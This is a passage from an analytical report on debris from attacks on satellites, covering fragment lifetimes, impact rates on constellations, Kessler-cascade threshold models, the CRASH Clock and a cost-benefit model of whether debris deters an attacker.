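| 500 km | 2 to 3 weeks | 3 months | 2 years |
| 800 km | 4 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1,200 km | 80 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |

A real cloud lasts longer than the figures for 300 and 500 km, because the impact throws some fragments into higher orbits, as happened with USA-193. Solar activity can also make the lifetimes several times shorter or longer. But the carbon-fibre pieces in the tests by Sakuraba and colleagues often had more area per kilogram than the NASA model predicts, so debris from modern satellites may fall somewhat sooner.

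A large object left intact can stay in orbit longer than the fragments it would break into if struck. The 2.1-tonne European satellite ERS-2 moved to a disposal orbit at about 570 km in 2011, and NASA expected it to take about 15 years to come down.

Geostationary orbit has practically no air, so the equation gives a rate of zero. The gravity of the Sun and Moon and the pressure of sunlight shift the fragments' orbits, but nothing brings the fragments down on any useful timescale.

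Collisions in geostationary orbit are much slower, though, averaging about 0.8 km/s according to De Marchi and colleagues. At that speed, a fragment must have about an eighth of a satellite's mass to shatter it, compared with 1/1,250 at 10 km/s. A weapon that climbed straight up from the Earth would hit its target at about 3 km/s, so it would need a mass of about 25 kg to shatter a 3,000 kg satellite and more than 4 tonnes to shatter a 500-tonne structure.

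### How often the fragments would hit other satellites

Suppose the 107,000 fragments over 1 cm from a 3,000 kg satellite spread evenly through a shell 500 km thick, centred on an altitude of 550 km. The shell has a volume of about 3.0 × 10¹¹ cubic kilometres, so it contains 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ fragments per cubic kilometre.

A satellite sweeps through this cloud like a net. Its area is about 37 square metres if it resembles the recent Starlink satellite that Lewis (2026) uses in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*. The expected number of impacts is the density of fragments times the relative speed, the area and the time:

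3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per km³ × 10 km/s × 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ km² × 3.16 × 10⁷ s ≈ 0.004 per satellite per year.

Across 10,000 satellites, that makes about 40 impacts a year, or about 30 with the 7.5 km/s that Lewis and Kessler use for this kind of calculation. Fewer than one of the 40 would involve a trackable fragment.

Fragments are densest near the height of the breakup, so assuming an even spread is crude, but it works fairly well for Cosmos 1408. For that satellite's 1,780 catalogued pieces, the same method gives 1.9 crossings a year per million square metres. Pardini and Anselmo's results imply about 1.8 at Starlink's altitude immediately after the strike.

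The rate would soon fall below 40. By the formula, about 70% of the fragments over 1 cm are smaller than 2 cm, and at 550 km a typical 1 cm fragment falls out of orbit in about six weeks. Fragments thrown up towards 800 km would take years to come down and would pass through the fleet's altitude on the way. Over its life, the cloud would therefore probably cause some tens of impacts. At 1,200 km the initial rate would be similar for a fleet of the same size, but it would persist for decades.

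In geostationary orbit, a similar cloud would spread through a much larger volume, and its fragments would hit satellites at much lower speeds. If the breakup pushed fragments away at about 100 metres per second, the initial impact rate per square metre would be less than a hundredth of the rate at 550 km. But there would be no drag to remove the fragments from orbit.

Scaling the estimate by the number of fragments gives the range for a 500-tonne structure:

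| Target and outcome | Fragments over 1 cm | Initial impacts per year on 10,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 kg satellite, shattered | 107,000 | 40 |
| 500-tonne structure, partly broken by a 50 kg projectile | 156,000 | 60 |
| 500-tonne structure, one 20-tonne module shattered | 440,000 | 170 |
| 500-tonne structure, wholly shattered | 4.9 million | 1,900 |

### What an impact would do

Few of these impacts would shatter a satellite. An aluminium ball 1 cm across weighs about 1.4 grams. At 10 km/s, it would deliver 0.12 joules per gram to a 575 kg Starlink satellite, about 1/300 of the threshold for shattering it. A fragment at that speed would need to weigh about 460 grams to shatter the satellite.

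Lewis and Kessler find that a shattered satellite typically yields about 112 fragments heavy enough to shatter another of the same mass. Scaling their results to a heavier target and lighter satellites hit by its fragments suggests that around 400 of the 107,000 fragments could shatter a Starlink satellite. If none of the 10,000 satellites moved out of the way, such collisions would initially occur at a rate of about one every six years.

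Smaller fragments make holes, and the damage depends on where they hit. Much of a satellite's 37 square metres is solar panel, which can lose a few cells and keep working. Sharma and Baskar (2025), in *Space Environment and Debris*, describe a 1.6 mm piece of debris that hit a radiator on the Space Shuttle at about 9 km/s. The debris left an entry hole 6 mm wide and went through into the structure behind. A 1 cm fragment would make a larger hole, but still a small one compared with a panel several metres long. The same review cites a 2010 forecast that small debris would shorten the working lives of large satellites in low Earth orbit by about 13% over 50 years, mainly by wearing out their solar panels.

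A hit on the body, where the computers, batteries and fuel are, is much more likely to end the mission. If the body makes up a quarter of the exposed area, about 10 of the 40 impacts would strike it. The actual share depends on the satellite's design and which way it faces.

### Comparison with the existing risk

De Marchi and colleagues estimate that debris between 1 mm and 10 cm would hit the kilometre-wide reflector about 2,000 times a year at its altitude of about 890 km. The fleet of 10,000 satellites has a little under half the reflector's area, so at that altitude debris of this size would hit it about 940 times a year. By ESA's estimates, roughly one piece in 150 in this size range is larger than 1 cm, so these larger pieces would hit the fleet about six times a year, and probably less often at 550 km, where drag removes debris faster. Even compared with six impacts a year, 40 extra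 would be a several-fold increase.

Sturza, Dankberg and Blount, who work for Starlink's competitor Viasat, reach a comparable result in *Resilience of LEO Constellations to Accidental and Intentional Fragmentation Events*. They simulated the breakup of single satellites in existing and planned constellations and tracked the rate of collisions energetic enough to shatter other satellites in the same group of orbits. One breakup multiplied that rate by 2 to 17. Destroying a 750 kg Starlink satellite at 530 km multiplied it by five for a few months. By the NASA formula, a 3,000 kg satellite would produce nearly three times as many fragments as the Starlink satellite. The simulated increases may be too high, because the background includes only catalogued debris, not smaller pieces that could also shatter a satellite.

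Losses to debris are hard to count. In 2011, NASA was still reporting new evidence about a particle impact on the Jason-1 satellite from nine years earlier. For Starlink, losses to debris can't exceed failures from all causes. Lewis cites a failure rate of 1.3% for all the Starlink satellites launched. If each satellite lasts five years, a fleet of 10,000 needs 2,000 replacements a year, so a 1.3% failure rate means about 26 failures a year.

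An operator that already replaces 2,000 satellites a year would notice ten more failures in the year after a strike but could afford to replace them. But if a 500-tonne structure shattered completely, its debris would initially hit the fleet at a rate of 1,900 impacts a year. With a quarter of those hitting satellite bodies, the fleet could lose nearly 500 satellites a year at that rate, almost 20 times its normal failures.

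## When does debris set off a cascade, and how fast does it grow?

In low Earth orbit, the fragments from a strike eventually fall. The amount of debris grows only if the fragments shatter enough other satellites on the way down to replace themselves. In 1978, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA described how this process, now called a Kessler cascade, could happen, in a paper subtitled *The Creation of a Debris Belt*. They treated objects in orbit rather like molecules in a gas, which collide at random and more often when there are more of them.

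Like an epidemic, a cascade grows if each dangerous fragment leads, on average, to more than one new dangerous fragment before it falls out of orbit. Below that rate, the number of fragments shrinks. The models below differ mainly in how well they assume satellites can avoid debris.

### The critical number

Lewis and Kessler revised a model that Kessler and Anz-Meador published in 2001. The model gives the number of intact objects above which collisions create debris faster than air drag removes it.

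The model starts with the number of breakups per year:

breakups = S² σᵢ V U + S F σ_f V U.

Here S is the number of intact objects per cubic kilometre, F is the number of fragments heavy enough to shatter an intact object, U is the volume of the region, and V is the average speed at which objects meet. The two σ terms are the areas within which a pair of objects would touch. The first part of the formula covers collisions between two intact objects, and the second part covers fragments that hit intact objects.

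Each breakup then adds N₀ dangerous fragments. N₀ is 112, Lewis and Kessler's median of counts that range from 25 for the Iridium satellite destroyed in 2009 to 145 for the DebriSat mock-up. They suspect the Iridium count is low because part of the satellite was not involved in the collision.

Drag removes the fragments. One that sinks at a speed da/dt takes Δa/(da/dt) to cross a layer of thickness Δa, and the layer's volume is 4πa²Δa, where a is the distance from the Earth's centre. The thickness cancels out, so a fragment's chance of hitting something depends on how many intact objects it passes and how slowly it sinks. The number of new dangerous fragments from each old one is

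R = N × N₀ × W × V × σ_f / (4πa² × da/dt),

where N is the number of intact objects between that altitude and 1,020 km, the top of the region studied. W is a small correction, 1.1, for orbits that are not quite circular.

The runaway threshold is the value of N that makes R equal to 1. In a standard textbook atmosphere, an average dangerous fragment at 800 km sinks only about 430 metres a year. With Lewis and Kessler's values for 2025, the threshold there is

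6.47 × 10¹⁴ m² × 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ m/s ÷ (112 × 1.1 × 7,500 m/s × 18 m²) ≈ 525 intact objects.

At 550 km the same fragment sinks about 11 km a year, and the threshold is about 13,000.

Below the runaway threshold, collisions between intact objects can still increase the number of fragments until drag removes them as fast as collisions make them. The unstable threshold is the number of intact objects above which the number of fragments levels off above its present value. Lewis and Kessler assume that there is now one dangerous fragment for every two intact objects. This puts the unstable threshold at roughly 70 intact objects at 800 km and 1,700 at 550 km, about an eighth of the runaway threshold.

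### Where low Earth orbit stands

Lewis and Kessler compared these thresholds with the catalogue of 28 March 2025, which listed more than 12,000 intact objects below 1,020 km. Every altitude from 420 to 1,000 km was well above the unstable threshold. Altitudes from 520 to 620 km were at or above the runaway threshold, and those from 620 to 1,000 km were well above it. In the model's results for the February 1999 catalogue, only altitudes from 800 to 1,000 km were above the runaway threshold. The thresholds have barely changed since the 2001 study, so the difference comes almost entirely from the number of satellites.

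The finding for 520 to 620 km, where many Starlink satellites fly, is marginal. About 10,000 intact objects were between 450 and 1,020 km, somewhat fewer than the threshold of 13,000 calculated for 550 km with the textbook atmosphere. Lewis and Kessler use a slightly different atmosphere and conclude only that the threshold "has now been exceeded or is close to being exceeded". The finding for higher altitudes is much firmer, because they put the range from 620 km upwards further over the threshold. *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions* (Lawler, 2026) instead describes the band around 550 km as the only one below 800 km that is over the runaway threshold.

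In the model, being over the runaway threshold means that the number of fragments will grow without limit if operators keep the number of intact objects constant. The calculation doesn't show when the debris would become a serious problem, so being over the threshold doesn't mean that a cascade is imminent.

Lewis and Kessler also left collision-avoidance manoeuvres out of the model because they doubted how well such manoeuvres work. Some fragments that can shatter a satellite are too small to track, and new fragments take time to enter the catalogue. Manoeuvres also make satellites' positions harder to predict, and in a very large constellation, the small risks that operators choose to ignore add up.

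### What avoidance changes

In 2026 Lewis concluded that leaving out manoeuvres had probably made the 2025 outlook too pessimistic, since Starlink satellites made up much of the catalogue and are known to dodge. The new version of the model assumes that dodging cuts a working satellite's collision rate to 1% of what it would otherwise be. It also includes satellites climbing to their working orbits or on their way down, and the 1% that fail and can no longer move.

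The failures matter more the higher a constellation flies. In a fleet of 10,000 that needs 2,000 replacements a year, a 1% failure rate adds 20 dead satellites a year, which can't dodge other objects. For a fairly compact satellite, with 0.01 square metres of area per kilogram, drag takes four or five years to bring it down from 550 km and about 200 years from 800 km. A fleet at 550 km would therefore have about 100 dead satellites in orbit at any time, while one at 800 km would eventually have about 4,000.

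Lewis tested 16 planned or existing constellations, each as if it were alone in an otherwise empty orbit. Nine exceeded a threshold. Three of these, OneWeb, Eutelsat Next and the third generation of Starlink, exceeded only the unstable one. The other six exceeded the runaway threshold, though for E-Space, Starcloud and Stampede the result depends on what the satellites turn out to be like:

| Constellation | Planned satellites | When it exceeds the runaway threshold |
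|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | 1,000,000 | With satellites like today's Starlink or the planned 3,000 kg model |
| E-Space | 453,963 | If its 10 kg satellites have no thrusters |
| Starcloud | 87,996 | If satellites have at least twice the mass and area of the first one launched |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | With as few as 300 satellites at 1,800 km |
| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | 20,000 | With satellites like Starlink's, but not with ones like Amazon's |
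| Guowang (China) | 12,992 | On the standard assumptions |

Starmind, Starcloud and Project Sunrise are all orbital data centres, so an AI system running on such a constellation would be on the kind of installation most likely to start a cascade without being attacked.

The number of satellites is a poor guide to the risk. A 15,000-satellite Starlink service for mobile phones stayed below both thresholds, while Eutelsat Next exceeded the unstable threshold with 528 satellites. Small design changes can also change whether constellations exceed a threshold. OneWeb and Eutelsat Next together would exceed the runaway threshold if their satellites lasted five years but not if they lasted eight, because longer-lived satellites need fewer replacements and so leave fewer failed satellites in orbit.

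The results for constellations far over the line are more reliable, because most of Lewis's simplifications are optimistic. The model leaves out all other satellites, existing debris (including rocket stages), and fragments below the minimum mass for a catastrophic collision, though Lewis notes that these fragments could still break up a satellite. It also assumes that satellites always complete the manoeuvres they attempt.

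Other models give very different limits. D'Ambrosio, Lifson and Linares (2022), in *The Capacity of Low Earth Orbit Computed using Source-sink Modeling*, estimated that about 12.6 million satellites could fit between 200 and 900 km, even with 7% of them failing. But their model assumes that fragments never shatter a whole satellite, which removes the main mechanism of a cascade, and they say they had not verified it. An earlier study by Lafleur, according to Gopalan and Honnappa, put the long-run capacity at a quarter of the number of intact objects in orbit in 2011.

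### What happens if avoidance is overwhelmed

Lewis treats the quality of avoidance as fixed. Gopalan and Honnappa, in a model from 2026, suppose that it gets worse as debris accumulates. Before a satellite can dodge a fragment, someone has to know the fragment's orbit accurately, and sensors and computers can keep only so many orbits up to date. In their model, the chance that a satellite fails to avoid a collision is

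α = α₀ + (1 − α₀) × q / (q + Q).

The number of fragments is q, and α₀ is the failure rate when there are hardly any. Q measures the avoidance system's capacity and is the number of fragments at which half of all predictions come too late. In one of the paper's examples, α₀ is 5% and Q is 10 fragments per orbital slot (room for one satellite). The failure rate is then 5% with no fragments and about 53% with 10 per slot.

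More fragments make collisions harder to avoid, and the additional collisions create still more fragments. At some launch rates, an orbital shell (a band of altitudes) can settle into a state with either little debris and effective avoidance or a lot of debris and poor avoidance.

In the example, the low-debris state lasts until the launch rate reaches 2.51 satellites per slot per unit of time. Near that rate, 99% of satellites complete their missions. Above it, the shell moves to the high-debris state, and operators must cut the launch rate to below about 1.85, a 26% reduction from 2.51, to reverse the change. At a launch rate of 4, only 17% of satellites complete their missions. The number of fragments still levels off at every launch rate, so the danger in this model is a jump to a much worse state rather than unlimited growth.

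If launches increase slowly past the tipping point, the fragment count stays low for some time before it jumps. An operator who watched only the debris would see nothing wrong until launches had already exceeded the safe rate.

More reliable manoeuvres help less than one might expect. Cutting the basic failure rate from 10% to 0.5% raises the tipping point from 2.04 to 3.19, but recovery then requires cutting launches by 39% instead of 15%.

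It isn't clear that real orbits have two states, because the paper's numbers are illustrative and its model covers a single shell with no debris entering from above. With enough avoidance capacity, the second state disappears. So far, Starlink's capacity has grown with demand. SpaceX reported 6,873 avoidance manoeuvres for the six months to May 2022. The figure for the six months to November 2025 was 148,696, according to *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025). Part of that increase reflects greater caution. According to Lawler, Starlink satellites now dodge when the chance of a collision exceeds one in 30 million, compared with one in 100,000 in 2022.

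### Could an attack start a cascade?

The two kinds of model suggest different answers to whether a strike can set off a cascade. In Lewis and Kessler's model, the threshold for runaway debris growth depends on the number of intact objects, not the number of fragments. A strike destroys an intact object and adds only fragments, so it can't push an orbit over the threshold.

How far below the threshold the orbit is still makes a large difference. If each dangerous fragment leads to R new ones, a cloud of N eventually produces a total of

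N + NR + NR² + … = N / (1 − R).

At half the threshold, R is 0.5 and the total is twice the original cloud. At nine-tenths of the threshold, the total is ten times the original.

In Gopalan and Honnappa's model, the number of fragments determines how well collision avoidance works. The shell has two stable states with an unstable balance point between them, and a debris cloud large enough to carry it past that point would send it to the high-debris state even if launches never changed. Gopalan and Honnappa study launch rates that stay constant or rise slowly, so applying their model to a sudden cloud is an inference. In the paper's example, with a launch rate of 2.2, the equations put the balance point at about 1.6 fragments per slot and the high-debris state at about 10.6. Each shattered satellite yields eight fragments, so an attacker would have to shatter roughly one satellite for every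 five slots. The exact tipping point would also depend on how many working and dead satellites were present. These figures describe a made-up shell, but the mechanism would apply to any orbit that had two stable states.

A rough calculation for real satellites suggests how large an attack would have to be. Lewis and Kessler find that the number of fragments above a given mass falls as roughly the 0.8 power of that mass. Scaling this up implies that completely shattering a 500-tonne structure would produce about 25,000 fragments that could each shatter a Starlink satellite, compared with about 400 from a 3-tonne satellite. If the 25,000 spread through a shell 500 km thick around a fleet of 10,000 satellites that never dodged, they would shatter about ten satellites in the first year. But heavy fragments tend to stay near the height of the breakup, and in a band only 100 km thick they would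 shatter about 50.

If fifty satellites shattered each year, they would add about 5,600 dangerous fragments a year, or 22% of the original number. At 550 km, drag removes such fragments in four or five years, which is also roughly 22% a year. So without avoidance, the fleet would be close to the runaway threshold, as Lewis and Kessler's model also suggests. Nearly all of these fragments would be large enough to track, and if satellites could avoid most of them, the fleet would be far below the threshold.

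Whether a cascade starts therefore depends on how long an attack would disrupt avoidance. It typically takes about 100 days to catalogue half the debris from a collision, according to Lawler. The delay could be longer here, because the shattered structure's 96,000 pieces over 10 cm would outnumber the whole current catalogue. Even if satellites could not dodge any of the heavy fragments for 100 days, the fragments would shatter about 3 to 14 satellites, adding at most about 1,500 dangerous fragments to the original 25,000. A temporary failure of avoidance at this altitude would probably not start a cascade, though a war that kept operators from tracking debris for years might.

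Smaller fragments would make the problem worse by disabling satellites, which could then no longer avoid collisions. A dead Starlink satellite at 550 km would fall within about a year, because its large, light panels create a lot of drag. At 800 km, it would take about 30 years.

### The CRASH Clock

Thiele and colleagues use their CRASH Clock to estimate how soon two tracked objects in low Earth orbit would come close enough for a possible collision if every satellite suddenly lost the ability to manoeuvre and to control which way it faces.

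The method is again that of a gas. The rate of close approaches between satellites in a shell is

½ × n² × A × v × volume,

where n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, A is the area that counts as a close approach, and v is the average relative speed. For randomly oriented circular orbits, v works out at four-thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 km/s at 550 km. In the 30 km band around that height, n is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which gives 0.09 approaches a day, or one every 11 days. Adding up all the shells and all the pairs of object types gives the Clock.

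The result has dropped sharply since 2018. The figures up to March 2026 come from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page, and the latest comes from Thiele and colleagues:

| Date | CRASH Clock |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2018 | 164 days |
| 1 January 2020 | 102 days |
| 1 January 2022 | 26 days |
| 1 January 2024 | 6.8 days |
| 25 June 2025 | 5.5 days |
| 26 January 2026 | 3.8 days |
| 20 March 2026 | 3.0 days |
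| 4 May 2026 | 2.5 days |

With the Clock at 2.5 days, the chance of at least one such approach within 24 hours is 33%. Thiele and colleagues suggest, as an arbitrary limit, treating a chance above 50% as dangerous, which corresponds to a Clock below 1.4 days.

In these figures, a possible collision is an approach within 10 metres between two satellites, or within 5 metres between a satellite and a piece of debris. Many such approaches would be misses. Thiele and colleagues chose these distances because satellites can be long and thin. The recent Starlink model they describe is about 29 metres across, and its average area understates how far it reaches. When they used distances based on average areas instead, the Clock for June 2025 rose from 5.5 days to 23. If the same ratio held for May 2026, that month's figure would be about 10 days. They also simulated actual orbits, and the number of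 approaches within 100 metres was within a factor of two of the formula's result.

The Clock doesn't measure how close the world is to a Kessler cascade. It stops at the first possible collision and doesn't follow the resulting debris. It leaves out objects too small to track, and it describes a complete loss of control, which has never happened. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a serious accident after which satellites could keep operating, but at greater risk.

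The Clock measures how much safety now depends on control. Since about 2020, approaches between two satellites have contributed more to it than approaches between satellites and debris, so its fall comes mainly from new satellites. The debris from one shattered 3,000 kg satellite would hardly change it. A completely shattered 500-tonne structure would produce 96,000 trackable pieces, which, spread through the shell used above, would cut the Clock from 2.5 days to about 1.6.

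An attacker could also start the Clock without hitting anything. Thiele and colleagues say a severe solar storm or a catastrophic software fault could cause a general loss of control over satellites, and Lawler adds cyberattacks as a possible cause. Collision avoidance deteriorated during a storm in May 2024, when nearly half of all working satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days to hold their height and collision risks became very difficult to assess. A cyberattack on a large constellation could therefore produce debris, although cyberattacks are often described as a clean alternative to missiles.

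### Would a cascade take hours?

Thiele and colleagues say that cascades take decades to centuries to develop, and that growth is slow in the early stage, which some researchers think has already begun. In the film *Gravity*, by contrast, a cascade destroys satellites across low Earth orbit within a few hours. A first hit could come that quickly, since Lawler notes that satellites would pass through a new debris cloud within minutes.

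A cascade grows slowly because the dangerous fragments are spread thinly through a large volume of space. Suppose that two Starlink satellites collided and produced 224 fragments, each able to shatter another satellite. In a fleet of 10,000 satellites that never dodged, those fragments would take about 11 years on average to shatter the next one if they spread through a shell 500 km thick, or about two years if they stayed within a 100 km band. At 800 km, where heavy fragments stay up for about 200 years, each round of a cascade could last many decades.

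The 2009 Iridium collision left debris near the thousands of pieces from China's test. No two satellites have collided since, even though nearly 20 times as many are in orbit now as in 2009. Collision avoidance and luck have both helped, but if a cascade took only hours, we would have seen one by now.

The closest thing to the film would be a general loss of control over satellites. The CRASH Clock's figures imply between 35 and 150 collisions between tracked objects in the first year, depending on how close an approach has to be to count as a collision. Most would be caused by uncontrolled satellites running into each other rather than by fragments from earlier collisions. Near 550 km, drag would start removing the uncontrolled satellites within months.

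Because a cascade would grow slowly, most of the harm would fall on later governments and operators, which makes the prospect of one a weaker restraint on an attacker. The exception is a crowded low orbit where collision avoidance has permanently failed. There, each round of collisions would take years instead of decades, and the attacker would see several rounds.

### Would debris trap people on Earth?

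Contrary to a second popular claim, a cascade would not close off space entirely, because a spacecraft passing through the debris is exposed to it only briefly. Forethought estimates that a rocket bound beyond Earth orbit spends eight minutes in the crowded zone. A satellite that works there for five years is exposed about 330,000 times as long, so each square metre of it is that many times as likely to be hit.

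Debris along the launch route would have to be about 20,000 times as dense as it is now to raise the chance of a fatal hit from Forethought's figure of one in two million launches to one in a hundred. No satellite could survive for long in an orbit with that much debris, so launches into it would have stopped well before then.

Even the debris from a completely shattered 500-tonne structure would come nowhere near that level. Spread through a shell 500 km thick, its 4.9 million pieces over 1 cm would have a density of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic kilometre. For a rocket that presents 100 square metres and spends the whole eight minutes inside the shell, the expected number of hits is

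1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per km³ × 10 km/s × 10⁻⁴ km² × 480 s ≈ 0.000008,

or about one hit in 130,000 launches. Counting pieces down to 1 mm would raise the figure to about one in 2,500, though the breakup formula probably overstates how many such small pieces a very large structure would produce, and many of the hits would do little harm. Rockets fail for other reasons much more often than that.

The main loss would be the use of particular orbits. If the amount of debris between 800 and 1,000 km kept growing, operators might have to abandon those altitudes for centuries, and fragments sinking from there would raise the risk for every satellite below. Rockets could still carry people to the Moon and satellites to geostationary orbit. After a strike, the attacker could launch replacement satellites almost as safely as before, but any placed in orbits near the debris would risk collisions for years.

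## Under what conditions should debris restrain an attacker?

An attacker that strikes a target in low Earth orbit could lose its own satellites to the debris, many of them months or years later. It would weigh that loss against the harm the target could do if left alone. If a simple inequality describes this choice, debris changes the decision only when the other reasons for and against striking are nearly balanced.

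### Three ways to deter an attack

RAND, a US research organisation, describes deterrence as the use of threats and promises to stop someone from doing something. In deterrence by denial, the threat is that the attack will fail, for example because the defender has divided one satellite's work among hundreds. In deterrence by punishment, the threat is that the attacker will suffer for attacking, for example because the defender will bomb its launch sites.

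Self-deterrence requires no threat, because the debris harms the attacker whatever the victim decides, and this makes it more believable than some threats of punishment. Flanagan, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Framework of Deterrence in Space Operations* that an attack on uncrewed satellites kills nobody, so a threat to retaliate with force may seem disproportionate and therefore hard to believe.

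### The attacker's choice

Suppose that a navy's ships are within range of a rival's missiles, and that the rival uses a reconnaissance satellite in low orbit to find them. The navy could shoot the satellite down. It should strike if

pL > sD + R.

- L is the loss the target threatens, which here is the ships the missiles would sink.
- p is the chance that the strike prevents that loss. It is lower than the chance of hitting the satellite, since the rival may have aircraft or other satellites that can find the ships.
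- D is the total harm the debris does to everyone's satellites.
- s is the share of D that the attacker bears or cares about. If the navy's country owns a fifth of the exposed satellites by value and ignores everyone else's losses, s is 0.2.
- R is all other costs, such as retaliation, the anger of allies and the price of the interceptor.

Retaliation could be severe. Dalal, Boley and Byers note in *Space Debris and Nuclear Strategic Stability* that the United States has publicly kept open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on the systems that command its nuclear forces.

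In a hypothetical example, the ships are worth $10 billion. The interceptor hits nine times out of ten, but half the time the rival would find the ships anyway, so p is 0.45 and pL is $4.5 billion. The debris destroys $1 billion worth of satellites, and the navy's country bears $0.2 billion of that loss. Other costs of $3 billion bring its total cost to $3.2 billion, which is less than $4.5 billion, so the navy should fire.

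The navy should also fire if there were no debris. Debris changes the decision only when pL lies between R and R + sD, here between $3 billion and $3.2 billion. Since the navy's country would bear a fifth of the damage, the total would have to exceed $7.5 billion to rule out this strike. If the total were only $1 billion, the navy should fire even if its country owned every satellite the debris hit, because pL would be $4.5 billion and R + sD would be $4 billion.

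*A Need for Speed?* (Goirigolzarri, 2019), a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, sets out a similar equation. The attacker's net gain is the chance of success times the benefit, minus the chance of punishment times the harm it would do the attacker, and the attacker acts if the result is positive. Debris needs its own term because it does harm even if nobody punishes the attacker. Goirigolzarri stresses that the benefits and harms are the ones the attacker perceives. Debris will not restrain a government that believes debris is harmless, even if the government is wrong.

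Costs and benefits also change as the other side responds. *Gaming Space* (Morgan, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) models this as a game in which one side chooses an attack, the other chooses a defence, and the first then chooses a way round that defence. Each option is scored on its effectiveness, feasibility, risk of escalation and political cost. The game may end with one side having an option that the other can't counter, or with neither side having a good one. It may also end with an attack that works very well but carries a high risk of escalation or a high political cost. A missile that reliably destroys its target but endangers every nearby satellite would be an example of such an attack.

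### Whose satellites are exposed

An attacker's own loss from debris depends on its own satellites, so a crowded orbit does not necessarily protect everything in it. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 satellites in a band of altitudes and everyone else has 1,000, so the attacker's share, s, is one half. If the others add 8,000 more, the total loss, D, rises fivefold and s falls to a tenth, so the attacker's own loss, sD, stays the same. Other owners' satellites add to the restraint only if the attacker cares about them, if their owners would retaliate, or if their wreckage would hit the attacker's satellites.

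For debris to restrain an attacker, the attacker's own satellites must also fly where the fragments go, mostly near or below the altitude of the strike. According to Dalal and colleagues, the United States relies mainly on geostationary satellites for nuclear warning and command, in systems of 5 to 23 large, expensive spacecraft. Debris from a strike at 550 km would not reach them. The US military is now adding hundreds of low-orbit satellites for communications and missile tracking. These would be harder for a rival to destroy one by one, but they give the United States more to lose from debris in low orbit.

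Earlier estimates for a fleet of 10,000 satellites at about 550 km can be scaled to two states, one with 6,500 satellites there and one with ten. If only hits on a satellite's body end its mission, the initial losses would be:

| Object shattered | State with 6,500 satellites | State with 10 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 3-tonne satellite | 6 or 7 a year | one per 100 years |
| 500-tonne structure | about 310 a year | one every two years |

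Both owners lose the same fraction of their fleets, about 5% a year in the case of the 500-tonne structure, so the larger owner loses far more satellites. A constellation of thousands can work almost normally without 5% of its satellites. A state with ten would probably lose none in a short war, but if it did lose one, that might be the only satellite it has for a particular job.

Dependence therefore matters more than the number of satellites. Burdette (2025) judges dependence by how well a state's forces can operate without satellites. By that measure, Russia depends on space less than the United States does. In Ukraine, Russian forces have often used ground-based communications, conventional artillery and missiles with pre-programmed routes. A state may also depend on satellites it doesn't own, such as a foreign internet constellation, and would share the harm if debris destroyed them.

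For a state that hardly depends on satellites, s may even be negative, meaning that the damage from debris would be part of the reason to strike. Dalal and colleagues suggest that such a state could deliberately carry out several destructive tests to fill space with debris and weaken countries that rely on satellites.

### How soon the harm comes

A government at war may care little about satellites it will lose after the war ends. Within three months, the debris from a 3-tonne satellite at 550 km would disable two or three satellites in a fleet of 10,000. The debris from a completely shattered 500-tonne structure would disable about 120, or just over 1%. Neither loss would much affect the course of a war.

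Debris at 800 km lasts much longer and may do more harm in total, but most of that harm comes too late to matter much to an attacker. Suppose the harm is spread evenly over 200 years, roughly the time a heavy fragment stays up at that altitude. A government that looks five years ahead counts 2.5% of it. A government that discounts future losses by 3% a year, a rate in the range economists often use for public projects, counts about a sixth.

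Debris would therefore strongly restrain an attacker only if a strike produced an enormous number of fragments at once, close to satellites that the attacker needs during the war.

The harm also depends on how quickly the attacker can replace what it loses. An operator that launches 2,000 satellites a year launches 500 every three months, about four times as many as debris from the 500-tonne structure would disable. Specialised military satellites are much harder to replace. Goirigolzarri cites an Aerospace Corporation study in which US government satellites took an average of 7.5 years from contract to launch, compared with two to three years for commercial ones. Later copies of an existing government design still took 3.3 years from the start of assembly to deployment.

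Goirigolzarri used a game model to test whether faster procurement would help deter attacks. In some versions the two sides were equally dependent on space, and in others one side was three times as dependent. Procurement speed affected which strategy was best more than it affected which side did better. A state with slow procurement did best by buying simple backups and acting with restraint during a conflict, while a faster one could use more complex systems and take a more assertive posture.

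### A cheaper way to disable the target

So far the navy has had only two options, to fire or to do nothing. In practice it might also jam the satellite. If jamming works with probability p′ and costs R′, firing is the better choice only if

(p − p′)L > sD + R − R′.

The left side is the extra protection that comes from destroying the satellite, and the right side is the extra cost. Suppose that jamming has a 0.3 chance of saving the ships and costs $1.6 billion, mainly through the risk of retaliation. Its net benefit is then $1.4 billion, while that of firing is $1.5 billion without the debris and $1.3 billion with it. Debris therefore leads the navy to jam the satellite instead of destroying it, but doesn't prevent an attack.

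Triezenberg, Langeland and Downing (2022), in *Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict*, used artificial intelligence to play out a game in which two powers invest in space systems and weapons over many years. They found the same pattern when one side improved its defences against kinetic attack. If attacking satellites served the other side's long-term interests, it switched to the next best weapon. Debris should have much the same effect, because it also makes kinetic attack less attractive without removing the reason to attack.

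Alternatives to kinetic attack are also harder to deter by other means. Flanagan and colleagues doubt that every attack on satellites can be prevented, particularly reversible ones such as jamming, which cost little and are less likely to escalate a conflict. But jamming can't replace a missile when the danger comes from what the satellite's own computers do. In that case p′ is close to zero, and the attacker must again choose between destroying the target and leaving it alone.

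### What the attacker loses by waiting

An attacker can also wait and strike later. Suppose that the navy thinks war will come with probability q. A strike today would save the ships with probability p₀ if war came, while a strike after war began would save them with the lower probability p₁. Striking now is the better choice if

q(p₀ − p₁)L > (1 − q)(sD + R).

The left side is the loss from waiting if war comes, and the right side is the loss from striking early if it doesn't. If p falls from 0.45 to 0.35 and q is 0.8, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.64, so the navy should strike now. If q is 0.5 instead, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1.6, so the navy should wait.

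As q approaches 1, the right side approaches zero. Debris gives an attacker a reason to wait only while the strike might still prove unnecessary. An attacker that is certain it will eventually have to destroy the target gains nothing by waiting, because the strike will create the debris either way.

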